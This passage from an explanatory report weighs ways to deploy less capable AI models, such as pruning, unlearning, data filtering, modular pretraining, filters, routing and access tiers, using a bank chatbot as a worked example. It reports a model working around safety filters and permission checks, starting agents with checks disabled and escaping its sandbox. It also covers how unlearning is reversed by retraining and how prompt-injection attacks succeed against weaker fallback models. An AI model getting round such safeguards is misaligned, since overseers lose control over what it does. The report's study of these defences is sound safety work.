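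The composition argument also has a gap, because people can know that an ability has parts without knowing what those parts are. The message about a late mother's gym payments in Portugal, for example, touches on at least three subjects. If the bank built eighty modules, one per subject, there would be 82,160 possible combinations of three. Some module would also have to work out which three a message involved, and that takes much of the broad understanding the design was supposed to avoid.

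El-Mhamdi and colleagues accept part of this. They list drafting emails and translation among the tasks that are extremely hard to specify, and they warn that a tool too closely adapted to one setting can fail outside it. They also define generality by what outsiders can ask for, so much of their case supports a narrow interface just as much as a narrow model.

### Training on narrow data alone

In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) tested whether small neural networks could learn a hard skill from examples of that skill alone. They used a puzzle made of 0s and 1s. In each of four simple tasks, the network had to work out whether the number of 1s in four particular positions was odd or even. In a composite task, it had to do the same for all sixteen positions together.

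None of the 40 networks trained on the composite task alone learned it within 2 billion examples. Another 40 trained on an equal mix of all five tasks, and 27 of them learned the composite one. Those 27 typically needed fewer than 200 million examples in total, of which fewer than 40 million were of the composite task.

This is probably because a network that has learned the simple tasks only has to combine four answers. The total is odd if an odd number of those answers are "odd". Without the simple tasks, the network has to find a pattern among sixteen positions at once.

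Some language tasks may work the same way. To sort out three overlapping charges, a model has to read, compare dates and subtract, and studying many examples of overlapping charges may be a very poor way to learn these skills. But Michaud and colleagues describe their puzzle as fairly contrived, and they note that self-driving cars don't need to train on a broad collection of text. The experiment shows that narrow training can fail badly, but not how often it does so on real tasks.

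### Cutting down a general model

A developer could instead train a general model and then prune it, which means deleting the parts the task doesn't need. Michaud and colleagues scored each neuron, a small unit of the network, by how much removing it changed the network's error on the chosen task. They deleted the lowest-scoring neurons and trained the remaining network on the task to repair the damage.

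Pruning would produce a narrow model if each skill had its own neurons, but in the puzzle networks, different skills often shared them. Even after pruning as hard as they could for one composite task, the researchers could often recover some ability at another. They separated the skills more cleanly by first training the network on the wanted task with a penalty for spreading computation over many neurons. They then could not recover any ability at the unwanted task, at any level of pruning.

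The researchers also pruned Llama-3.2-1B, an open-weight model with about a billion parameters, to specialise it in Python code. After some further training to repair the damage, deleting neurons at random worked about as well as deleting those with the lowest scores. The model's Python ability doesn't seem to be in separate neurons from its other abilities, or at least the scoring method could not tell them apart.

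Pruning was still an efficient way to make a small model. For a given size and amount of data, the pruned Llama predicted Python better than models trained from scratch, whether they learned from a larger model or directly from the code. But Michaud and colleagues measured the pruned language model only on Python, so it may have kept many other abilities. If the bank pruned a model for fee questions, it would have to do the scoring and repair, then test separately for any other abilities that remained.

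### Distilling one skill

Distillation trains a student model only on its teacher's outputs for the chosen examples, so it seems like a natural way to narrow a model. How narrow the student ends up depends on the abilities it had before distillation.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained one 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean and another on English only. They then trained two student models to imitate the English-only model. One student started as a copy of the bilingual model, and the other started from random weights. Both learned to match the English-only model almost perfectly, on Korean text as well as English. When the researchers then trained both students on some Korean text, the formerly bilingual one relearned the language quickly, while the other learned it about as slowly as the English-only model did.

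Companies usually build a specialist model from an existing small general model, as in the six-step procedure from Belcak and colleagues. The resulting model may behave like a specialist but still have much of the general model's ability.

Starting from random numbers avoids this, but then the student has to learn English as well as banking. By a common rule of thumb, a model needs about 20 training tokens per parameter. The bank's new text and replies come to 900 million tokens a month, enough for a model with 45 million parameters. That is less than a twentieth of the size of the Llama model that Michaud and colleagues pruned. A larger student would need text from elsewhere, which would make it broader again.

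### Unlearning

In unlearning, a developer tries to remove one ability from a finished general model, using examples of what to remove and what to keep. In the simplest version, further training makes the model worse at predicting the unwanted text while preserving its performance on the rest. A widely used alternative called RMU scrambles the model's internal activity when it processes unwanted text. Both methods cost little because the developer doesn't have to train a new model or label much data. Lee and colleagues, for example, labelled less than 0.01% of the original training text.

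Researchers check whether the ability is really gone by retraining the model briefly and seeing how fast it comes back. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a 2026 survey, describes an experiment in which ten unrelated training examples restored most of the hazardous abilities that RMU had suppressed. It also reports that changing the model's internal activity, without altering any parameters, brought its score on a test of hazardous biology back to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% before the unlearning.

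Newer methods slow the recovery without preventing it. With the method in *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026), a model scored 58.4% on the biology test after 100 steps of retraining, compared with 64.5% for a simpler method. Each question has four answer choices, so guessing would score about 25%.

Unlearned knowledge can also return by accident. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) notes that ordinary fine-tuning on an unrelated task can undo the unlearning. A bank that fine-tuned such a model on questions about fees might restore its knowledge of dangerous biology without anyone noticing.

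Lee and colleagues found a more durable method, which is to unlearn first and then distil the result into a fresh student. To save computing, they also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation. The student's starting parameters are

(1 − α) × unlearned parameters + α × β × random numbers

The student starts as an exact copy of the unlearned model when α is 0, and from scratch when α and β are both 1. The strongest setting resisted relearning as well as a model trained from the start on perfectly filtered data, while using only 60–80% as much computing. That would still be a huge amount of computing for a frontier model, and the 60–80% figure comes from small models and simple language and arithmetic tasks.

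Retraining is a direct threat only if an attacker can change the model's parameters. The bank's customers can't do that to a model behind an API, though they may still find a prompt that gets round the unlearning. A provider that sells fine-tuning can repeat the unlearning after each customer's training. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) found that none of the methods it tested resisted fine-tuning, but that reapplying the unlearning with little computation restored some of the effect. Once a provider has released an open-weight model, it can't reapply unlearning to copies that other people have altered.

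### Leaving dangerous material out

A provider can avoid much of this problem by removing dangerous material from the data before training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Deep Ignorance* with knowledge related to biological weapons, using harmless questions on neighbouring subjects as a stand-in for dangerous ones. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens.

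Their filter first flagged documents that contained at least two suspicious terms. A small classifier could then determine which flagged documents to keep. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training set. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, over ten times as much as models with the best safeguards added after training could withstand. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles didn't restore the missing knowledge either.

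The protection looks much weaker when measured in money. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that someone with suitable data could reverse it with less than $100 of computing. O'Brien and colleagues expect the data to be harder to get than the computing. The hazardous-knowledge tests and texts they used cost over $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble.

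That obstacle disappears where the data are easy to get. Maiwald and colleagues trained models on proteins instead of words and left out viral proteins. This made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but hardly affected their performance on the rest. Training on the missing proteins restored that ability, and the computing cost only about $80 even for the largest model.

Filters can also hide individual words and phrases instead of whole documents, as Rathi and Radford (2026) did with medical text in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They chose medicine because it is a harmless subject that is easy to measure. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. It did slightly worse at biology and no worse at other subjects. When they filtered whole documents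 instead, the fraction was about one-thirtieth.

The factor of 7,000 describes how little the model learned during its first training. Regaining the knowledge afterwards takes far less work than you would expect from that figure. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) directly measured how much work relearning takes and tried to increase it. They filtered medical documents out of ordinary training, but after every 50 ordinary steps they used some of those documents for one step in the opposite direction, which made the model worse at predicting them.

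In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reserved part of a network for biology and deleted that part after training. The table shows how many tokens of retraining each treated model needed to match an untreated model at predicting text on the removed subject.

| Treatment | Biology, 254 million parameters (Shilov and colleagues) | Medicine, 1 billion parameters (Glarou and Jaggi) |
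| --- | --- | --- |
| Unlearning with RMU | 13 million | 0.15 million (after filtering) |
| Filtering documents | 85–92 million | 0.10 million |
| Filtering words and phrases | – | 0.23 million |
| Deleting a reserved part | 92 million | – |
| Filtering plus training in the opposite direction | – | 2.09 million |

The two studies used different subjects and training texts, so only the figures within a column are comparable. Recovering the removed knowledge took about 20 times as many tokens after training in the opposite direction as after filtering alone. But that was still only 2.09 million tokens, about 0.01% of the roughly 20 billion the model had originally learned from. The model also lost some knowledge of biology along with the medicine.

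### What filtering misses

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models answered well. Adding a safeguard after training blocked this, but no combination of defences withstood both retraining and supplied text. An assistant that can search the web could therefore find some of what its provider had filtered out.

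Filtering also seems better at removing facts than habits. A model needs precise information to answer a question about a virus, and only a small share of its training text contains it. It doesn't need such information to be rude or to go along with a harmful request. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is why filtering toxic text has worked less well in other studies. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) similarly finds that filtering has lasting effects when it removes a whole field of science or engineering, but not when it targets toxicity or a niche topic. The paper leaves open whether models could work out dangerous abilities from harmless text.

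Hacking is probably the hardest ability to exclude because, as AISI noted, it tends to improve along with programming. A provider could leave security papers and collections of attack code out of the training data, but a model that can find bugs to fix them has most of the skills needed to exploit them. Removing enough programming text to prevent that would ruin the model for many of the provider's best customers.

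Commercial filters don't necessarily target dangerous knowledge. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's developer removed duplicates, sexual or otherwise unsuitable content, and personal data, but was still only planning to detect text related to particular harms in future training.

### One model with removable parts

Some customers, such as a laboratory that develops vaccines, have a good reason to want the dangerous material. Rathi and Radford suggest offering a filtered model to the public and an unfiltered one to trusted users. With filtering alone, each additional combination of subjects needs another training run.

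Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, get many combinations of abilities from a single training run. They add small modules, one per sensitive subject, to an ordinary network that all subjects share. For example, virology text always updates the virology module but updates the shared network only some of the time. Switching that module off later removes most of the model's knowledge specific to virology.

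The main test used an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Each module can be switched on or off, which gives 16 possible versions. The researchers compared five of these with five models trained separately on filtered data and found similar performance, using a fifth of the training compute. A small amount of retraining, about half a million tokens, also restored much less of the switched-off knowledge than of knowledge removed by unlearning.

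The modules also worked better than filtering when the labels were poor. The researchers removed half the labels from the training data, so that a filter would miss a lot of sensitive text. The filtered models then predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model does after 85% of its training. The models with modules did only as well as an ordinary model does after 60%. That is clearly better, but it still leaves a lot of ability, some of which is presumably general skill with language.

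Roland and colleagues tested models with up to 5 billion parameters and found that the separation improved as the models got larger. They measured how well the models predicted text, before the further training that turns a model into an assistant. They also warn that it may be impossible for any method to separate abilities that overlap heavily, as hacking and programming do.

If the method works at full scale, a provider could switch off virology, nuclear physics and some of the cybersecurity for every bank, at almost no extra cost per customer. The model would still be able to do far more than answer bank customers. In the experiment, the core learned from general web text, scientific papers and every programming language in the collection except Lisp, so it could still write Python with all four modules off. A provider could move more subjects into modules, but the core has to keep the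 ordinary English, arithmetic and general knowledge needed to handle the message about the gym in Portugal, and with those it can also do a customer's homework.

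## Can a general model be restricted while it is in use?

Deployers and providers can restrict a running model in several ways, but nearly all of them control what people can get out of the model without changing its abilities. The table lists six kinds of restriction, from the outermost to the innermost.

| Restriction | What it limits | Example at the bank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions | What the model tries to do | The system prompt says to discuss only cards, fees and opening hours |
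| Input and output filters | Which messages and replies get through | A separate program stops requests for computer code |
| Permissions | Which data and tools the model can use | The assistant can read the fee schedule but not change accounts |
| Routing | Which model answers | Suspicious requests go to a weaker model |
| Access tiers | Which customers get looser safeguards | The bank has stricter biology filters than a vaccine laboratory |
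| Inner computation | How much of the model runs | Part of the network stays off during fee questions |

Instructions, filters and permissions leave the model's abilities intact, and routing only chooses between complete models. A provider could offer access tiers by altering the model for some customers, for example by switching off modules like those Roland and colleagues tested. The tiers Anthropic sold in late 2026 combined filters with routing instead, so the underlying model stayed the same. Only limiting a model's inner computation makes it less capable while it answers, and researchers have tried that only on very small models.

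### Instructions and filters

An instruction takes almost no effort to add, but it works only if the model follows it, and models differ widely in how reliably they do. A filter is a separate program, often a small AI model trained as a classifier, that checks each incoming message or outgoing reply, so it doesn't depend on the main model following instructions.

Filters also block proper requests. Suppose a filter blocks 90% of the 200 off-topic requests the bank receives each month, and wrongly blocks one proper request in 1,000. It would block 180 off-topic requests and about 2,000 proper ones. If each wrongly blocked request costs the bank 50 cents, the filter costs $1,000 a month and saves $9 in tokens.

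A filter makes more sense against rare, serious harm. A filter that removed 90% of the $500 a month in expected damage from helping criminals would be worth having if it wrongly stopped fewer than 900 messages a month, or about one in 2,200.

Anthropic put filters of this kind on Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. They covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model by distillation. Anthropic made them deliberately strict, and they were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak (a way to get past the safeguards on almost any request) and found none. AISI made some progress towards one in a short test.

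The strictness also lowered performance on tasks outside cybersecurity. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 technical tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, while Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, scored 60.9%. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) points out that the tasks cover subjects such as physics simulation and formal proofs, and that none involve cybersecurity. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so chance alone could just about produce a gap that size. But Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which an earlier, less precise version of its cyber filter had intervened.

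Filters are also vulnerable to persistence. If each attempt gets past a filter with probability q, the chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If q, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is one in 1,000, someone who tries 1,000 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. *No More, No Less* uses this formula to argue that safeguards around a model can't make up for an ability that remains in it. The bank can partly address this problem because its customers log in, which lets it limit each customer's attempts. If it locked the chat after ten blocked messages, the chance of success would fall to about 1% per account.

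### Permissions as a substitute for less capability

Whether the bank can buy the strongest model and rely on tight permissions to keep it safe depends on how the harm would happen. If the assistant can change accounts, tight permissions prevent most of the harm. In the earlier estimate, a $25 cap on refunds removed 90% of the expected harm. If the assistant can only chat, it has hardly any permissions to remove, and the expected $500 a month in help to criminals remains.

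A narrow interface can close part of that gap. Claude Security, an Anthropic product, scans a customer's code for vulnerabilities and suggests repairs for a person to review. It runs on Mythos 5.1, yet Anthropic offers it to all its enterprise customers, most of whom could not get direct access to Mythos without vetting. They see the model's findings but can't type their own requests to it. The bank could similarly have customers choose from a menu of eighty questions. Nobody could then ask for a Python script, but customers also couldn't ask about unusual problems, such as a gym in Portugal that is still charging their late mother's card.

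Permissions are a weaker substitute when the model is an agent with powerful tools, because a capable agent may find a way round them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that, in rare cases during the company's internal use, the model worked around safety filters or faulty permission checks. In very rare cases it started other agents with their permission checks turned off. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, and the aim was always to finish the user's task. An outside tester also saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed-off environment meant to contain it, to read files outside it.

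The bank's refund cap is much harder to get round because it is in the payment code, and an assistant whose only tool is a refund request has no way to attack that code. Limiting an assistant's permissions instead of its capability is therefore most convincing when its tools are simple and have fixed limits, and least convincing when it can run commands on the bank's computers.

A deployer can also check each action as it happens. One Anthropic safeguard uses two filters, one that looks for planted instructions in what the model reads and one that blocks dangerous tool calls. Anthropic tested it in 110 web-browsing scenarios with ten attacks each. Without the safeguard, 29 of the 1,100 attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded, and with it none did, so the true success rate for such attacks is probably below about 0.3% when the safeguard is on. However, the attacks were developed against an older model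 and did not adapt to the new defences.

A harder coding test used an automated attacker that had practised on the test scenarios against earlier Claude models. The filter on incoming material by itself cut the attacker's success rate from 57% to 13%. Anthropic considers this attacker stronger than most real ones, which wouldn't know the deployment in advance or get 200 attempts at each scenario.

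### Does routing for cost also lower risk?

A router designed to save money sends easy requests to a cheap model and hard ones to a strong model. A router designed for safety does nearly the opposite, sending dangerous requests to a weak model or to no model at all. A request for a working attack program is both hard and dangerous, so a router designed to save money would probably send it to the strongest model available.

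Suppose the bank sends 95% of its messages to Claude Haiku 5.5 and the hardest 5% to Claude Fable 5.2. Its monthly bill falls from $18,800 to about $1,235. If serious criminal requests are always among the hardest 5%, the expected $500 of damage doesn't fall. The bank would do better to check first whether a message is about banking, and send only hard banking questions to Fable.

When Anthropic's safety filters flag a request to Fable, an older and weaker model can answer instead. Anthropic's tests of planted instructions show how this can affect security. The table covers Fable 5.1 without the extra filter for planted instructions. The rates for the last two tests are calculated from Anthropic's totals.

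| Test | Share sent to a weaker model | Attacks that worked on the weaker model | Attacks that worked on Fable 5.1 itself |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmark of known attacks | 23% | 0.06% | 0.07% |
| Coding, first attacker | 95% | 9.8% | 0 of 369 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 64% | about 89% | 0 of 2,826 |
| Web browsing | 16% | about 12% | about 0.9% |

On the benchmark of known attacks, the switch made no difference. In the other three tests, most or all of the successful attacks worked on the weaker model. These results reflect what a deployer would experience, but they don't compare the models fairly, because the requests sent to the weaker model are the ones the filters flag, and these may include the most effective attacks. A filter for hacking requests can therefore send an attack to a model that is easier to trick. Anthropic says it is working on how its filters interact.

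Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 with this routing behaved slightly worse overall than Mythos 5.1, because the older models answered some requests that Mythos would have refused. But the older models' answers were less useful to a wrongdoer, so the failures were less harmful.

For the bank, refusing a flagged request is better than passing it to the weaker model. Suppose the filters catch 95% of serious criminal requests, and the weaker model's help would allow $1 million of damage instead of $5 million. The expected harm drops from $500 a month to $120 if the weaker model answers flagged requests, and to $25 if they are refused. Refusals would block useful work at a security company, but bank customers seldom have a good reason to ask about attack programs.

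Refusal is also the default for deployers. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, a flagged request sent to Fable 5 through the API got no answer unless the customer had enabled a fallback. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* likewise tells API customers to set up the fallback themselves.

A deployer might skip the router and buy a cheaper model, but can't tell from price alone which model will resist attacks better, because that varies by task. Sonnet is a cheaper line of Claude models than Opus. With reasoning on and no filter for planted instructions, the stronger coding attacker succeeded in 19% of attempts against Sonnet 5 and 91% against Opus 5. Some, but not all, of Opus 5's coding failures came from an older model that answered flagged requests in its place. Sonnet also did better at web browsing (0.3% compared with 2.1%), but worse when the models operated a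 computer by looking at the screen and clicking (2.3% compared with 0.2%).

Routing also can't stop someone from combining models. paddo reports that testers at Trajectory Labs could not get a working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, despite 74 hours of work and 6,500 requests. They got four when they also used a second, weaker model.

### One model, two tiers

Access tiers give different customers different safeguards. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 9 November 2026) describes two products that use the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone. Organisations that do beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

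In most of Anthropic's own applications, flagged cybersecurity questions to Fable 5.2 go to Claude Opus 4.8 and flagged biology questions go to Claude Opus 5. Anthropic can lift the safeguards for vetted customers one field at a time. For instance, when it launched the first Fable, it planned to let some biologists use the model without the biology filters while keeping the cyber filters on.

Outside those fields, the tiers perform almost identically. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. They also cost the same. This suits a bank that wants the strongest possible assistant, but not one that wants an assistant with fewer abilities. Fable can still write software and plan long projects, and a customer that needs neither gets no discount.

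Anthropic separates its tiers by what is dangerous, whereas least-capability deployment would separate them by what the task requires. A provider could sell a banking tier that answered only banking questions. Built with Anthropic's present approach, that tier would amount to the off-topic filter described above and would likewise block some ordinary questions by mistake.

Tiers also depend on vetted customers not sharing their access. If a laboratory offered Mythos through a public chat window, every visitor would get the looser safeguards without being vetted.

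Restrictions of this kind can even increase excess capability in everyday products. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic at first considered no existing safeguards sufficient for a model like this and let only a handful of organisations use it. Less than three months later, it released a public version with new safeguards. A bank can now buy a model that it could not have bought without those safeguards. Whether the bank's customers are safer than they would have been with the older model depends on how well the safeguards work.

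One of Fable's safeguards might push a deployer towards a weaker model. By default, Anthropic requires customers to let it keep their data for 30 days for safety monitoring. A bank, for example, might not want a provider to store its customers' messages for that long. Anthropic is preparing a version that keeps the data on the customer's own systems and runs automated monitoring there.

### Limiting what the model can compute

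In *No More, No Less*, researchers led by Paulius Rauba of the University of Cambridge apply least privilege inside the model. They define privilege as the set of internal calculations a model can reach while it processes a request. Lowering the privilege, g, leaves the model with fewer calculations to draw on, without permanently changing its parameters. Their design has three parts:

1. A monitor collects signals about the request, such as its wording, the user's role or how uncertain the model is.
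2. An allocator uses those signals to choose a value of g.
3. An enforcer runs the model at that value.

The allocator should keep the average privilege as low as possible while the model still performs well enough:

minimise the average of g(x), subject to average score ≥ u₀

Here x is a request, g(x) is the privilege it receives, and u₀ is the required score. Suppose the bank sets u₀ at 97% correct answers. On routine messages, 95% of the total, the model is right 98% of the time at either g = 100 or g = 1,000. On the other 5%, it is right 40% of the time at 100 and 90% at 1,000. If every message gets a privilege of 100, the average score is 95.1%, which is too low. If every message gets 1,000, the average is 97.6%. An allocator that could recognise the unusual messages would also reach 97.6%, with an average privilege of 145 (0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 1,000).

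The enforcer works on the model's matrices, the grids of numbers by which each layer multiplies its input. It replaces a matrix W with the product of two others, B and A, and then uses only the first g pieces of that product:

W(g) = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + … + B_gA_g

B₁ is the first column of B and A₁ is the first row of A. For example, let B₁ = (1, 1), A₁ = (2, 2), B₂ = (1, −1) and A₂ = (1, −1).

| g | Rows of W(g) | Output for the input (1, 2) | Output for the input (2, 1) |
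| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | (0, 0) and (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 1 | (2, 2) and (2, 2) | (6, 6) | (6, 6) |
| 2 | (3, 1) and (1, 3) | (5, 7) | (7, 5) |

At g = 1, this layer adds its two inputs but doesn't calculate their difference, so no choice of input will make it show which is larger. At g = 2, it calculates the difference again. The matrix is the same size at both settings, so the rest of the model needs no changes.

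Cutting pieces off an ordinary model ruins it, because it was trained using all of them. The researchers therefore trained the model further. At every step they ran it once at full privilege and once at a random lower setting, and trained it to do better at both. After that, its performance fell gradually as they lowered g.

### What the tests found

The researchers first trained small models on three simple tasks: checking whether brackets match, comparing the lengths of two strings of letters, and finding a short string inside a longer one. They compared several allocators. One used a fixed setting chosen in advance. Another started at the lowest setting and moved up a step whenever the model was too uncertain of its answer. The table gives accuracy, with the average g in brackets. The results are averages over three required accuracies (80%, 90% and 95%).

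| Model and task | Full privilege | Lowest setting | One chosen setting | Step up when uncertain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-1B, brackets | 99% (2,048) | 87% (128) | 91% (469) | 90% (240) |
| Pythia-1B, finding a string | 100% (2,048) | 76% (128) | 92% (597) | 89% (291) |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, comparing lengths | 99% (896) | 71% (56) | 92% (485) | 90% (223) |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, finding a string | 100% (896) | 78% (56) | 93% (299) | 90% (178) |

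In these four cases, stepping up used between 12% and 25% of full privilege and lowered accuracy by 9 to 11 points. It also required running the model more than once on uncertain requests. Low privilege settings reduced accuracy most on harder problems, which fits the design's assumption that easy work needs little privilege.

A low value of g doesn't guarantee that a model has lost any particular ability. Pythia-1B still compared lengths with 96% accuracy at its lowest setting, and a third model, Llama-3.2-1B, scored at least 96% on all three tasks at one-sixteenth of full privilege. This is a problem if the bank wants to remove those abilities, though it helps if the bank wants to keep them.

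The researchers therefore also tried to remove chosen subjects from Qwen2.5-0.5B. They searched for a few places in the network where lowering g would hurt performance in chemistry, or in chemistry and biology together, while reducing scores in other subjects by no more than about one percentage point. They found suitable combinations in both cases. This is closer to what a bank would want, but the researchers named the subjects to remove, and naming everything a bank assistant doesn't need would take far longer.

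The researchers also tested whether a lower setting removes an ability or only hides it. They told Pythia-1B to write a poem about the moon instead of answering questions about brackets, then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to recover the answers. At g = 512 and above, the model mostly followed the instruction, but the probe could still find the right answer. At g = 64 and below, the probe did little better than guessing. The instruction had only hidden the ability, whereas the low setting seems to have removed it. But the model couldn't do the task at that setting under any prompt, so the test doesn't show that selectively removing a subject, such as chemistry, removes it as thoroughly.

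All the models had about a billion parameters or fewer, and nobody knows whether the method would work on a frontier model. The researchers also acknowledge that people may be able to recover suppressed abilities through clever prompts or further training. That is hard to reconcile with their argument that repeated questions can't bring back an ability unless the allocator grants more privilege. The argument holds for a calculation that is entirely switched off, as in the small matrix above, but a large network may have another way to reach the same answer.

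A low average is also a poor goal for security. In the bank example, average privilege fell from 1,000 to 145, but the unusual messages still got 1,000. An allocator that raises g when the model is uncertain might also give high privilege to a criminal's difficult request, just as a cost router would. As a remedy, the researchers mention setting a ceiling for each request that the allocator can't exceed. The bank would then have to decide how many unusual messages it was willing to get wrong.

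### A theorem about least privilege

*No More, No Less* acknowledges that there may be fundamental limits to this kind of control and cites a theorem about privacy from Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024), in *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*. Suppose the bank wants an outside company to identify complaints without seeing the messages themselves. The bank could send a list of numbers computed from each message, called a representation. Under least privilege, the company could use those numbers to recognise complaints but learn nothing else from them.

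Stadler and colleagues measure both usefulness and leakage by how much they improve a guess:

- usefulness = log₂(accuracy with the representation ÷ accuracy without it)
- leakage = log₂(accuracy with the representation and the label ÷ accuracy with the label alone)

The label is the correct answer to the task, here "complaint" or "not a complaint". Usefulness concerns guesses about the label, and leakage concerns guesses about any other fact, such as the customer's age. Leakage excludes anything the label already reveals, since anyone who provides the service has to learn the label.

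The theorem applies when every label has some chance of being right for every input. In that case, no representation, however it is made, can have usefulness above a number γ while keeping leakage about every other fact at or below γ.

If half the messages are complaints, the company would be right 50% of the time by guessing. If the representation raises that to 90%, its usefulness is log₂(0.9 ÷ 0.5), or about 0.85. The largest leakage must then be at least 0.85, which means the representation improves the company's guesses about some other fact about the message by a factor of at least about 1.8, for example from 10% right to 18%. The theorem doesn't identify that fact, which could be sensitive or trivial.

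The exception is a task in which the input completely determines the label. If the company only needs to know whether a message contains the word "card", the bank can check that itself and send a yes or a no, so the company learns only the label. Complaints are different because people disagree about what counts as one, so even a carefully chosen label is uncertain.

The theorem limits how well the bank can hide facts about its customers from a company that receives these representations. It concerns the information in data rather than the skills of a model, so it doesn't prove that a model able to answer questions about fees must also be able to write Python. A leak of less than one bit about a message is also very different from the ability to break into a network.

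The exception resembles a pattern in the evidence on narrow models, where sorting messages under fixed labels is easy to isolate, unlike answering whatever customers type. But that pattern comes from experiments and the nature of the tasks, not from the theorem. A method like the one in *No More, No Less* could succeed or fail at removing a skill without contradicting the theorem.

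## Which policies would change what deployers choose?

The bank's chat-only frontier assistant has an expected harm of $510 a month, but nearly all of it would fall on other people, so the bank has little reason to count it. Making the bank pay for that harm would probably not change which model it chooses, because the amount is small compared with what the models cost. Better information about when a weaker model is good enough could have more effect on that choice.

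### A charge for risk

The break-even formula can include risk if each model's cost per request also covers the expected harm to other people. With r_g for the general model and r_s for the specialised one, the break-even volume becomes

V\* = (F/T + M + H) / ((c_g + r_g) − (c_s + r_s))

At 2 million requests a month, the specialised model's fixed costs of $30,000 a month come to 1.5 cents per request. It costs 0.9 cents less per request to run than a frontier model, so it is the better choice only if the frontier model's expected harm is more than 0.6 cents higher per request, or $12,000 a month.

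The estimated $510 is only 0.026 cents per request. A $12,000 charge would be justified only if the chance of serious help to a criminal were about 1 in 420 each month, rather than 1 in 10,000. Nobody has measured that chance, so the right charge might be trivial or large enough to change what deployers choose.

Even a large charge might not lead the bank to use a specialised model. Suppose the frontier and specialised models both get 99% of questions right and the small general model gets 97% right, which means 40,000 more wrong answers a month. Suppose also that the government charges $15,000 a month for the frontier model's risk and 1% of that for the small model's. The table shows the monthly cost of each option, including the cost of the small model's extra wrong answers.

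| Cost to the bank of a wrong answer | Frontier, no charge | Frontier, with charge | Small general, with charge | Specialised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 cents | $20,000 | $35,000 | $14,150 | $32,000 |
| 60 cents | $20,000 | $35,000 | $26,150 | $32,000 |
| 90 cents | $20,000 | $35,000 | $38,150 | $32,000 |

If a wrong answer costs the bank 30 cents, the small model is cheapest with or without the charge. At 60 cents, the charge moves the bank from the frontier model to the small one. It moves the bank to the specialised model only at 90 cents. With no charge, the bank prefers the frontier model if a wrong answer costs more than 45 cents. A charge equal to the estimated harm would hardly matter, because it would raise that threshold only to 46 cents.

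Some deployers also pass up savings they could get without any charge. If a bank whose customers mostly ask routine questions won't switch to the label-sorting classifier to save nearly $16,000 a month, it probably won't switch when a charge adds another $510 to the savings.

### Liability and insurance

Liability makes whoever is held responsible pay for harm to others. The Air Canada ruling gave companies a reason to buy more accurate chatbots, which may mean more capable models. Liability would discourage excess capability only if a court held somebody responsible for the help an assistant gave a criminal.

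Holding the provider responsible would be difficult. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, explain that liability usually depends on whether the harm was foreseeable. The developer of a task-specific system knows what it is for and often builds it with the customer, but the developer of a general model can't foresee most of its uses. The law also tends not to blame the makers of products with many lawful uses. Telephone makers, for example, aren't liable for crimes that people organise by phone.

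The bank knows what its assistant is for, and after the Chipotle case it could hardly claim that requests for other things are unexpected. But the victim of a cyberattack would have to discover that an AI assistant had helped the attacker and identify which one. If one victim in ten managed this, the bank's expected liability would be about $50 a month.

Liability could even discourage specialisation. Under the American "component parts doctrine", the supplier of a part is liable for harm done by the finished product only in certain cases, such as when the part was defective or the supplier played a substantial role in fitting it. The doctrine depends on a court being able to tell the part from the product. Wang and colleagues point out that fine-tuning changes the model itself, so a court may have to work out which behaviour came from the provider and which from the fine-tuning. A bank that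 rents an unaltered model might therefore have a simpler case against its supplier than one that has fine-tuned it.

An insurer could turn uncertain liability into a regular premium, with a discount for less capable models. But claims would be too rare to show how big the discount should be. If an insurer covered 1,000 banks, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious claim each month, it would see about one such claim a year. Providers also replace their models about once a year, so the insurer would have to rely on tests of the models instead.

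### What competition does

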